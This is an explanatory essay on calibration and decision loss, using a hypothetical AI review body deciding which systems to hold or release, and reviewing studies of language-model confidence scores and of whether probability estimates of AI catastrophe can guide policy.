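To measure the resulting loss, suppose the body has 300 systems to review, 100 at each of three scores. As before, the true probability of harm is the square of the score, holding a system incurs a loss of 1, and releasing a harmful one incurs a loss of 20.

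| Score | True probability | Harmful systems among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 16 |

If the body treats the scores as probabilities, all three exceed its threshold of 0.05, so it holds all 300 systems at a cost of 300. If it uses the base rate of 21/300, or 0.07, it again holds every system at the same cost. If it squares the scores, it holds only the top group, at a cost of 100, and releases the other two. Those two groups contain five harmful systems, whose release costs another 100, for a total of 200.

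Using the raw scores leads to the same loss here as using the base rate, but only the raw scores can be improved without new information about the systems. Squaring them reduces the loss by 100. The base rate assigns 0.07 to every system, so nobody can recover the three groups from it.

Verma and colleagues describe how a forecast's average loss, under a large class of scoring rules, splits into a calibration error and a refinement error, which measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the forecast is known. For the Brier score, the calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast and p, the frequency of the outcome among cases with the same forecast. The refinement error is the average of p(1 − p).

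| Number used | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | AUC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.0304 | 0.0609 | 0.0913 | 0.76 | 300 |
| Base rate | 0 | 0.0651 | 0.0651 | 0.50 | 300 |
| Calibrated score | 0 | 0.0609 | 0.0609 | 0.76 | 200 |

The base rate has a much better Brier score than the raw scores, yet using it saves the body nothing. The calibrated score's Brier score is only 0.0042 better than the base rate's, but using it cuts the cost by a third. The Brier score correctly identifies the calibrated score as the best of the three, but differences in Brier score are a poor guide to how much the body would save. AUC can't distinguish the calibrated score from the raw one.

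A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about what comes next. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a 1998 result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra. Each day a forecaster gives a chance of rain, and an opponent who knows the forecaster's method decides whether it rains. If the method is predictable, the opponent can choose a dry day whenever the forecast is above 0.5 and a wet day otherwise, which keeps the average error at one half or more. But if the forecaster draws each forecast at random from a suitable distribution based on the record so far, the average gap between forecasts and frequencies shrinks towards zero. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands the subject.

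The base rate is also unreliable when the mix of systems changes. If 200 of the next 300 systems belong to the top group and 50 to each of the others, about 11.5 percent will be harmful, so 0.07 is no longer calibrated. The squared scores remain calibrated as long as the frequency of harm at each score stays the same. If those frequencies differ between populations, one predictor may not work equally well for all of them. Verma and colleagues show that even the predictor that minimizes the worst loss across several populations can have different calibration errors in each.

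### What calibration adds to a correct ranking

If a score is a strictly increasing function of the true probability, it carries the same information as its calibrated version. The body can square a score of 0.2 to get 0.04, and take the square root of 0.04 to get 0.2 back. Any policy based on one number therefore has a counterpart based on the other that holds the same systems, so the best policy has a loss of 200 with either.

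The ranking alone already removes many bad policies. There are eight ways to hold or release the three groups, but since riskier systems have higher scores, only four need consideration:

- hold nothing, at a cost of 420
- hold the top group, at a cost of 200
- hold the top two groups, at a cost of 220
- hold everything, at a cost of 300.

The body needs the translation only to choose among these four.

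Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove two results for any decision with two actions and two outcomes. The best policy that uses only a score replaces each score with the frequency of the event at that score and applies the usual threshold. If the frequency never falls as the score rises, the user can instead keep the original scores and move the threshold, here from 0.05 to about 0.224. They point out that this saves no work, because the user must estimate the same frequencies from past cases to find the new threshold.

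Replacing scores with frequencies also works when the ranking is wrong. In the earlier records, where the four score levels had 0, 10, 2 and 60 harmful systems per hundred, no single cutoff on the original scores could hold levels 2 and 4 while releasing levels 1 and 3. The recalibrated scores are 0, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.6, so a cutoff of 0.05 produces that policy.

### One threshold and many

A single user with fixed stakes can rely on uncalibrated numbers as long as each one is on the same side of their threshold as the true frequency. Hu and Wu give the example of someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least 0.5. Half the forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6, but it rains on 20 percent of the days with the lower forecast and 80 percent of the days with the higher one. Correcting the 0.2 error in every forecast would not change any of this person's decisions.

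When a number is on the wrong side, Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the average loss per case is

K × |frequency − threshold|,

where K is the cost of acting needlessly plus the extra cost of wrongly failing to act. For the review body, K is 1 + 19 = 20. Holding a system with a true probability of 0.01 therefore wastes 0.8 on average, and holding one with 0.04 wastes 0.2. For 100 of each, the total is 100, which is what the body saved by squaring its scores.

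Counting wrong decisions can therefore be misleading. Loi and Heitz give the example of people who use a recommendation score to choose films. Watching a film is worth 1 to someone who likes it and −1 to someone who doesn't, and skipping it is worth 0, so they should watch when the probability of liking it is above 0.5. Two groups of users might watch the same number of films that they should have skipped. If the true probability of liking those films is near 0.4 in one group and near 0.1 in the other, the first group loses about 0.2 per mistake on average and the second loses about 0.8.

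Loi and Heitz accept that a miscalibrated score could leave a film viewer no worse off, but they think it very unlikely that every score would be on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability. This is even less likely with many viewers. Someone who could instead read a book worth 0.5 should watch the film only if the probability of liking it is above 0.75, so the score must also be on the correct side of 0.75.

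The table below shows the same problem for users who review the 300 systems with different losses from holding. Each user loses 20 from a harmful release.

| Cost of holding | Threshold | Total cost with raw score | Total cost with base rate | Total cost with calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| 2.5 | 0.125 | 520 | 420 | 350 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 600 | 420 | 420 |
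| 10 | 0.5 | 420 | 420 | 420 |

Users with very low or very high thresholds lose nothing by treating the raw scores as probabilities. Users who lose 2.5 or 5 by holding a system would do better to release everything than to treat the scores this way, even though the scores rank the systems perfectly. The theorem guarantees that the calibrated score is never the worse choice.

A score must be calibrated to lead to the right choice at every possible threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove this by supposing that a score differs from the frequency of the event among the cases given that score. A user whose threshold is halfway between the two will then make the wrong choice. The top group has a score of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.16, so the halfway threshold is 0.28. A user with that threshold holds each of these systems at a loss of 5.6, when the average loss from releasing it would be 3.2.

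A forecaster who publishes one number for many readers can't know all their thresholds, so they have reason to aim for calibration at every probability. The review body can focus on whether a frequency is above or below 0.05.

### Average calibration error and decision loss

No score is perfectly calibrated in practice, so people measure how far it is from perfect calibration. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between the score and the observed frequency. The gaps for the 300 systems are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.24, so the ECE is about 0.163.

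Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss as the most any user could gain from having the numbers calibrated, if all payoffs are between 0 and 1. They prove that this loss is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. Here up to 20 is at stake on each of the 300 systems, so some user must lose at least 0.53 per system, and none can lose more than about 6.5. The users in the table who pay 5 to hold a system lose 0.6, and the review body loses 0.33.

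The gain from calibrating can be larger than swap regret. When the body trusts the raw scores, it holds every system. Its only possible swap is to release them all, which would raise its cost from 300 to 420, so it has no swap regret. Yet calibrating the scores would lower its cost by 100. Hu and Wu's measure includes this loss because it lets the user respond differently to scores that had led to the same action. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) defines regret in this finer way, so that it equals the gain from calibrating.

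A low ECE is reassuring only when the stakes are modest, because the loss that a given calibration error can cause grows in proportion to the stakes. Suppose a program gives each of 1,000 systems a probability of harm of 0.0001, when the true frequency is 0.001. The ECE is only 0.0009. But if a harmful release causes a loss of 5,000 and holding a system causes a loss of 1, release is the better choice only when the probability of harm is below 0.0002. A decision maker who relies on the program's probabilities will therefore release every system, with an average loss of 5 per system instead of the 1 from holding it.

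Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that ECE counts a gap of 0.05 equally wherever it occurs. A program that is 55 percent confident and right half the time is wrong slightly more often than its confidence implies, but one that is 95 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time is wrong twice as often as its confidence implies. They propose dividing each error by the stated chance of error and averaging over all cases. The resulting ratio is about 1 for a calibrated program, and 10 if one of the 1,000 systems proves harmful. They also prove that for any dataset with at least one wrong prediction, confidence values can be chosen that keep ECE below one divided by the number of cases while making the ratio arbitrarily large.

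The measure corrects a real fault, but a single failure still isn't strong evidence. Even if the true probability of harm were 0.0001 for every system, about one in ten batches of 1,000 would contain a harmful system.

The worst-case decision loss is hard to measure. Bairaktari and colleagues imagine calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite sample, almost every forecast is a different number, so each appears with only one outcome. Someone who knows the outcomes could choose the best response to each forecast. Measured against those responses, the users' estimated loss is at least 1/9 however large the sample is, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

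Their solution is to change how people use the forecasts. If users round the numbers before acting on them, each rounded number covers many cases, and one can estimate the users' losses. One simple scheme uses about as many steps as the cube root of the number of cases. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a smoother measure that needs less data. Rounding is reasonable when the guarantee must cover every user, but it can be too coarse for a particular one. With 1,000 past systems, the simple scheme has about ten steps, each 0.1 wide. All scores below 0.1 would round down to 0, including those on either side of the review body's threshold.

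### Decision loss before and after recalibration

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether calibration error predicts how much people gain from recalibration, using six pre-trained language models to detect hate speech in 14 datasets. They varied how heavily they penalized missing hate speech and wrongly flagging a text, which gave 11 decision thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. They applied nine methods of improving the models' confidence scores, five of which only recalibrated the scores.

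The formula above was used to estimate the loss from miscalibration for each model, dataset and threshold. These estimates explained 88 percent of the variation in the gain from isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method. ECE and three other measures of calibration error predicted the gain from all five recalibration methods very poorly. One would expect this from the umbrella example, because those measures ignore the user's threshold.

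Isotonic regression also produced larger gains than the other four recalibration methods and was at least ten times faster than any of them. Methods that retrained part of the model, or trained a second model on its output, often produced even larger gains. They can use differences between texts that have the same score, which recalibration can't. The slowest of these methods took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

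The theorem doesn't cover this further gain, because it considers only policies that see the score. Suppose that the 100 systems with a calibrated probability of 0.04 are really two groups of 50, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.07. The body releases all of them at an expected cost of 80. If it could tell the groups apart, it would hold the riskier 50 and release the rest, for a total of 60. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this spread of true probabilities behind one number the grouping loss. They prove that its average cost per case is at most

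(K/2) × (√(V + d²) − d),

where V is the variance of the true probabilities and d is the distance from the calibrated number to the threshold. For these 100 systems, V is 0.0009 and d is 0.01, so the limit is about 21.6 in total, and the body's actual loss is 20. The limit falls as d grows, so hidden differences are most likely to matter when the calibrated number is close to the threshold.

In the hate-speech tests, an estimate of this loss explained about half of the variation in how much the more resource-intensive methods gained beyond isotonic regression. Calibration errors, Brier scores and AUC each explained at most a tenth. The tests covered one kind of task with plenty of labelled examples, so the gains may differ in size for other decisions. The formulas still apply to any decision with two actions and two outcomes.

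### Users who know something else

The theorem also assumes that the user has no information besides the score, but a doctor who consults a risk score has usually examined the patient too. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tries to explain why people often struggle to use calibrated confidence values and sometimes decide better with uncalibrated ones.

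Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a reasonable person who would hold one system would also hold any other system for which the score and the person's own worry are both at least as high. They prove that in infinitely many situations every policy that fits this assumption performs worse than the best policy, even though the score is perfectly calibrated and the person's worry rises with the true risk.

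This can happen to the review body. Suppose a reviewer inspects 300 systems, and each one leaves the reviewer either calm or worried.

| Score | Reviewer | Systems | Harmful | Frequency | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | calm | 150 | 0 | 0 | release |
| 0.04 | worried | 50 | 8 | 0.16 | hold |
| 0.08 | calm | 50 | 6 | 0.12 | hold |
| 0.08 | worried | 50 | 2 | 0.04 | release |

The program's score is calibrated, since 8 of the 200 systems scored 0.04 are harmful, as are 8 of the 100 scored 0.08. The reviewer's worry is also informative, because 10 percent of the systems that worry the reviewer are harmful, compared with 3 percent of the others. Yet the systems that score high and also worry the reviewer are fairly safe. Perhaps a harmless quirk both raises the score and worries the reviewer, while real faults usually do only one of these.

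The best policy is to hold the two middle groups, for a loss of 140. A consistent reviewer can't follow it, because it means holding a worrying system at 0.04 and releasing one at 0.08. The best this reviewer can do is hold every group except the first, for a loss of 150. That is still much lower than the loss of 260 from following the score alone, so the example is no reason to ignore private information.

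The problem arises because the score is calibrated on average across the reviewer's moods but not within each mood. Making the program more accurate on its own data won't necessarily solve this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can remain even if the score is the true probability given everything the program can observe, because the person may have observed something the program can't.

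The problem disappears if the true frequency never falls when the score and the person's own confidence both stay the same or rise. Some consistent policy is then optimal, and small violations of this condition still leave one that is close to optimal. Calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's confidence is one way to meet the condition. For the 300 systems, this gives the four frequencies in the table, and comparing each with 0.05 gives the best policy. The program needs the reviewer's level of worry as an input before it produces a number, and few such programs take that input today.

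Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in existing data on people who judged the period of a painting, whether a comment was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed and whether someone had a high income. They analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 participants in the United States, who stated their confidence before and after seeing a program's confidence. On average, participants raised their confidence more when the program's was higher, whatever their initial confidence, as the theory assumes.

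Participants had a higher AUC with the program's help than before it on all four tasks. But with help they beat the program alone only on the city task, where the frequencies broke the condition just once. On the income task, which had the largest violations, the AUC was 0.773 for participants alone, 0.799 with help and 0.800 for the program alone. This pattern fits the theory, but the four tasks differ in many other ways that could also explain it, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution. They say the next step is an experiment that changes the program's confidence values while keeping the task the same.

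## Learning the translation from scores to frequencies

Acting on a calibrated score is the best policy for someone who sees only the score, so the review body still needs a way to get calibrated scores. It can use a record of past systems, with each one's score and whether it caused harm, to learn how scores translate into frequencies of harm. Suppose the body released 400 systems in a trial. The true probability of harm is again the square of the score, but the body doesn't know this.

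| Score | Systems | Harmful | Observed frequency | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

By chance, the two middle frequencies are in the wrong order. A body that relied on them would hold systems scored 0.2 and release those scored 0.25. On the next 400 systems with the same mix of scores, its expected total loss would be 345, compared with 300 under the best policy, which holds the systems scored 0.25 and 0.4.

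### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

One way to limit the effect of chance is to assume that the translation has a simple shape. Platt (1999) proposed this for support vector machines, which are classifiers whose raw output isn't a probability and can be any number, positive or negative. Platt scaling turns a score f into

p = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)),

and the user chooses A and B to fit past cases. As Lin, Lin and Weng explain in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, the best values minimize

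−Σ (t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)),

where t is a target for each past case. The obvious targets are 1 for a harmful system and 0 for a harmless one. Platt moved them slightly inwards, to (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of harmful and harmless cases. For the 400 systems, the targets are 28/29 and 1/375. Without this change, a score that happened to separate a handful of past cases perfectly would produce probabilities of 0 and 1.

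Fitting the trial data gives A of about −7.55 and B of about 4.71. The four scores then translate to 0.019, 0.039, 0.056 and 0.156, all on the correct side of 0.05, so the body would find the best policy. The chance reversal has little effect because 400 cases are used to estimate only two numbers.

Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of harm rise linearly with the score. When A is negative, it never changes the order of two systems, so it relies on the score's ranking being correct. Here the linear assumption is a fair approximation for scores between 0.1 and 0.4, but a poor one for lower scores. A system scored 0.02 has a true probability of 0.0004, but the fitted curve gives it 0.010, about 26 times the true value. This error makes no difference at a threshold of 0.05, but at 0.001 it would lead the body to hold a system that it should release.

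Isotonic regression makes a weaker assumption, that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. Going from the lowest score to the highest, the user merges neighbouring groups wherever the frequency falls, gives both their combined frequency, and repeats this until the frequency no longer falls anywhere. In the trial, the frequency falls from 0.06 to 0.04 between the two middle groups, so the user merges them. Together they contain 10 harmful systems among 200, or 5 percent, so the translated values are 0.01, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.16.

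The merged value happens to equal the body's threshold, so the body has no reason, based on the records, to prefer holding these 200 systems or releasing them. The next 400 systems will cost 320 on average if the body holds both middle groups and 325 if it releases both. Either is better than acting on the separate frequencies, but the body can no longer distinguish the group at 0.2 from the group at 0.25, which the original score ranked correctly.

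Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, show that this merging is equivalent to replacing the ROC curve with its convex hull, which fills in every dent with a straight line. Martin-Maroto and colleagues note that the ties it creates can change the AUC, although a strictly increasing translation can't. In the trial, the AUC rises from 0.713 to 0.723 only because the merging removes a reversal from the same records on which the user measures the AUC.

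If the ranking is wrong, isotonic regression hides the error. In the earlier records with 0, 10, 2 and 60 harmful systems per hundred, it would merge the middle two groups and assign both a rate of 6 percent. The body would then hold the top three groups, for a loss of 300, although holding only the second and fourth would reduce the loss to 240. *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (2022) calls the assumption that the ranking is correct the key limitation of isotonic regression and offers a method that relaxes it.

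Isotonic regression can also be badly calibrated on new cases. *Venn predictors and isotonic regression* (Vovk, 2012) proposes fitting it twice for each new case, once as if the case had turned out harmful and once as if harmless. This gives a pair of probabilities, and the one that matches the actual outcome is guaranteed to be calibrated if past and new cases are alike in a sense explained below. For a new system scored 0.1, the pair is 0.010 and 0.020, so the body can release it. For one scored 0.2 or 0.25, the pair is 0.0498 and 0.0547, which lie on either side of the threshold, so the body can see that it has too few records to decide.

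The choice between the two methods depends mostly on the amount of data. According to the encyclopedia article *Platt scaling*, isotonic regression works better, particularly when there is enough training data. With few cases, Platt's method relies heavily on the assumed shape of its curve, which helps if that shape is roughly right.

### A cutoff that limits the average loss

The body can also use its records to choose a cutoff without estimating any probabilities. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that keeps the expected loss on the next case at or below a limit α. Suppose that the body holds every system at or above a cutoff and counts only the loss from harmful systems that it releases. For each system this loss is 0 or 20, and lowering the cutoff can never increase it. The body chooses the highest cutoff for which

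n/(n + 1) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of past cases, R is the average loss they would have caused at that cutoff, and B is the largest possible loss.

| Systems held | R | Left side of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| Scored 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Scored 0.25 or more | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Scored 0.2 or more | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| All | 0 | 0.05 |

With a limit of 0.5, the body holds the systems scored 0.25 or more.

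To see why the rule works, suppose the body knew the outcomes of all 400 past systems and the next one. It could choose the highest cutoff at which the average loss over all 401 is at most α. If the next system is equally likely to be any of the 401, its expected loss is that average. The body doesn't know the next outcome, so it assumes the largest possible loss, 20. This can only lower the cutoff, and a lower cutoff can only reduce the loss.

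The argument doesn't require a probability for any single system, or even a correct ranking. If the score is poor, the body can still stay within the limit, but it must hold more systems to do so.

In return, the body gets a guarantee about the average loss. The expected loss from releasing a system is 0.2 if it scored 0.1 and 0.8 if it scored 0.2. Since the body holds back the other half, the average across all systems is 0.25, well within the limit, but the expected loss for systems that scored 0.2 exceeds it. Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026), in *ReCIRC*, found the same pattern in images of the colon. They limited the share of polyp pixels that a program could miss to 10 percent, and the misses were concentrated in the difficult images. Their remedy is to estimate how each case's expected loss changes with the cutoff, then give each case the cutoff that brings its expected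 loss to a common level. In all eight of their settings, this produced the lowest average risk in the worst-off group. The limit on the overall average holds even if the estimates are poor.

The average is also taken over the different sets of past records that could have been drawn, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit, so a body with unusually harmless records may pick a cutoff whose true expected loss is above the limit. Conformal prediction, a related method, limits how often a set of candidate answers misses the true one. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) find that applied researchers sometimes wrongly describe its guarantee as "personalized".

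The rule also leaves out the downside of holding systems back. If the body added that downside to the loss, a lower cutoff would reduce one part of the loss and raise the other, and the proof would fail. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to the worst possible loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) restores a guarantee for stable procedures, roughly those whose chosen setting would change little if the next case were added to the records. With the original rule, the body can cap the harm from its releases, but it must decide separately whether the cap justifies holding back the systems it does.

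The proof depends on the next system being equally likely to be any of the 401. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the joint probability of the observations. The cases needn't be identical or even independent. But exchangeability fails if developers change how they build systems, if users find new uses for them, or if someone designs a system to get a low score. The body's own decisions can also break exchangeability. If it holds every high-scoring system, it never learns which of them would have caused harm, so its later records cover only low scores. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives more weight to the past cases most relevant to the new one, but this helps only if someone can identify those cases.

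### When the base rate changes

A common failure of exchangeability is a change in the share of harmful systems. Bayes' theorem shows what this does to the translation. Among systems with a given score,

odds of harm = (share of harmful systems with that score / share of harmless systems with that score) × (number of harmful systems / number of harmless systems).

If harmful systems still get the same scores as before, and so do harmless ones, only the last ratio changes. The correction is therefore

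new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds).

The trial had 27 harmful systems and 373 harmless ones. Suppose harmful systems become twice as common relative to harmless ones, so the base rate rises from about 7 to about 13 percent. For a system scored 0.2, the odds of being harmful rise from 1 to 24 (a probability of 0.04) to 1 to 12 (about 0.077), so the body should now hold it. The right cutoff on the raw score falls from about 0.224 to 0.16.

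The ranking stays the same because the change multiplies every system's odds by the same number. The AUC also stays the same, because it depends only on how scores are spread within the harmful group and within the harmless group. A body that monitored only the AUC would therefore not notice a problem while it released systems it should hold.

A change in the base rate doesn't always require this correction. In the earlier example of 300 systems, the top group grew from 100 to 200 and the base rate rose from 7 to 11.5 percent, but the frequency of harm at each score stayed the same. Applying the correction would raise a correct estimate of 0.04 to 0.067, and the body would hold systems that it should release. So the body has to know why harm has become more common. During an epidemic, more patients have the disease but the sick show the same symptoms as before, so a score based on symptoms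 needs the correction. If a clinic begins to see older patients and its score already accounts properly for age, the old translation still works.

### How many harmless cases are enough

A translation is hardest to learn where harm is rare. Suppose that n systems with the same score all proved harmless. If each had an independent probability p of causing harm, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about

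p = 3/n.

The body therefore needs about 60 harmless cases, and no harmful ones, to get the bound below its threshold of 0.05. If the loss from a harmful release is 20,000 instead of 20, the threshold falls to 1 in 20,000 and the body needs about 60,000. One harmful system in the record raises these numbers to about 95 and 95,000.

A correct ranking reduces the number of cases the body needs. If 60 systems scored 0.2 have all proved harmless, the bound on their rate of harm also applies to systems with lower scores, because those are less likely to cause harm. Without the ranking, the body would need 60 cases at each score.

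Someone who cares only about the average result might find a 95 percent bound too strict. Conformal risk control needs fewer cases because it limits the expected loss without attaching a confidence level to that limit. Suppose a harmful release causes a loss of 20, holding a system causes a loss of 1, and the body has seen no harm in past cases. To keep the expected loss from releasing everything at or below 1, the rule requires 20/(n + 1) ≤ 1, or at least 19 past cases. For a loss of 20,000, it requires 19,999. Under either standard, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the loss.

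Fitting a curve has the same problem. The Platt curve from the trial gives a probability of about 0.009 even at a score of zero, so with a threshold of 1 in 20,000 the body would hold every system. That figure comes from the assumed shape of the curve, since 400 cases contain almost no information about risks that small. Shared faults reduce the information further, because 60 systems built on the same underlying model may provide far less evidence than 60 independent cases. For AI catastrophe, there are no past outcomes to count.

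### Confidence scores from language models

Language models answer many questions with known answers, so researchers can test how well the models' confidence discriminates and how well it is calibrated. Here the event being predicted is a correct answer, so AUC compares the models' confidence in correct answers with their confidence in wrong ones.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and Qwen 80B) on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer using one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and they also computed confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the four options.

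The computed confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it is the better starting point for judging whether an answer is right. But when the models were allowed to decline questions, the stated confidence helped predict which ones they declined, beyond what the computed confidence could predict.

Other tests gave similar results. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) averaged results over five models and found that, on every dataset, confidence expressed in words discriminated less well than either the probability of the words in the answer or how much the model's repeated answers differed in meaning. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, a signal from inside the model, and the agreement among its repeated answers. Their ECEs were almost the same (0.036,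 0.037 and 0.043, respectively). Yet the agreement signal had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy varied much more from one confidence level to another. Part of that gap may arise because the pooled figures cover a somewhat different set of questions for each signal. Still, a user comparing only ECEs would have had no reason to choose the agreement signal, although it was the most informative of the three.

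The timing of a confidence score also matters. In *Beyond Calibration*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUC of 0.500 on mathematics problems when it gave its confidence before solving them, and 0.791 when it gave it afterwards. This improvement is much larger than the margins of error, which were about ±0.09. Calibration generally improved too, but the gains were modest for factual recall. A model's forecast of whether it can do a task may therefore be much less useful than its judgement of finished work.

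Newer or more accurate models don't reliably give better confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Greater scale and more reasoning generally helped, but the most accurate model didn't have the best confidence scores, and newer models sometimes did worse than older ones. Several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, so it can't show which of the two was at fault.

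Training can improve calibration without improving discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, minus the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome. Calibration error (ECE) fell during training, but discrimination (AUC) did not rise.

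They trace this to how the model stated its confidence before training. Qwen3-8B and two other small models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of their responses, and their confidence was high even when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the rewards for what it produces, so a model that almost never states a low confidence gets little chance to learn when to do so. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each confidence value shrinks proportionally as the model states that value less often. Qwen3-8B could still lower its average error by shifting among a few high values, which doesn't require telling right answers from wrong ones.

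Their solution is to fine-tune the model first on examples with a wide range of confidence values. The target for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result, 1 or 0. If the model solves a question 40 percent of the time, a correct response gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2, so the average target across its responses is still 0.4. The model often solves a question every time or never, which would make most targets exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. With this extra stage, calibration and discrimination improved across five training methods and 16 benchmarks, while accuracy stayed about the same.

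A good calibration result may not hold when the task changes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recalibrated several models that classify users' requests, using temperature scaling, which divides a model's internal scores by one fitted constant before converting them to probabilities. After recalibration, one multilingual model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045 on Portuguese requests overall, but 0.312 on those about dates and times. ECE estimates tend to be too high for small groups, which explains part of the difference. But if users began asking mostly about dates and times, the overall ECE would no longer indicate how well calibrated the model was on their requests.

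Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they moved Qwen3-8B, trained with the reward but without the extra stage, from one mathematics test to a harder one. Its accuracy fell by 39.1 percent, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7 percent. A translation learned on the easier test would therefore greatly overstate how often the model was right on the harder one, even if confidence separated right answers from wrong ones equally well on both. In that case the odds correction could fix the translation, but only for someone who already knew the model's accuracy on the harder test.

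## Whether estimates of AI catastrophe are more than rankings

People learn how to convert scores into probabilities from cases with known outcomes, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet. When an expert puts the chance of one at 10 percent, the number might be a probability, or it might mean only that the expert thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than an asteroid strike and less likely than a recession.

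An expert's 10% estimate of AI catastrophe is more than a ranking if the expert would stand by what it implies. They should think the catastrophe about as likely as a wheel with 100 equal sectors stopping on one of ten named ones. Their answers should also be roughly consistent with 10% when they are asked for the odds, the chance of no catastrophe, or the chances of the steps that lead to one. An expert who passes these tests has a degree of belief they can use in their own expected-value calculations, but anyone else, such as a government, still needs a reason to adopt it.

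### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments have no good reason to rely on these estimates. They start from the political premise that a state must be able to justify restrictions on people's freedom to the people affected. For instance, a government that banned the open release of AI models would be requiring people who benefit from those models to give them up because of a speculative risk. The argument covers only public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unique events can have probabilities in principle, and that companies may find such forecasts useful.

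A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, with a theory, or with personal judgement backed by a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI extinction.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

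Defenders of such forecasts reply that many serious risks lack a clear reference class. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet governments still have to judge whether a particular military move would make their use more likely. That need is a good reason to make forecasts and to ask what would change them, but it doesn't show that the numbers are at the right level.

Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* extends the objection to people who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief. It follows the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that they too must decide what kind of event they are judging. AI extinction could count as a new technology going wrong or as a catastrophe for a whole species, and the estimate differs depending on which description is used. A person could average the two estimates, but the result would depend on how they are weighted, and no record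 determines the weights. If the estimates are 1 percent and 20 percent, equal weights give 10.5 percent, while weights of nine to one in favor of the lower estimate give 2.9 percent.

A theory can replace past cases as the basis for estimating a catastrophe's probability. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact must be to darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI catastrophe, where the unknowns concern technological progress and governance.

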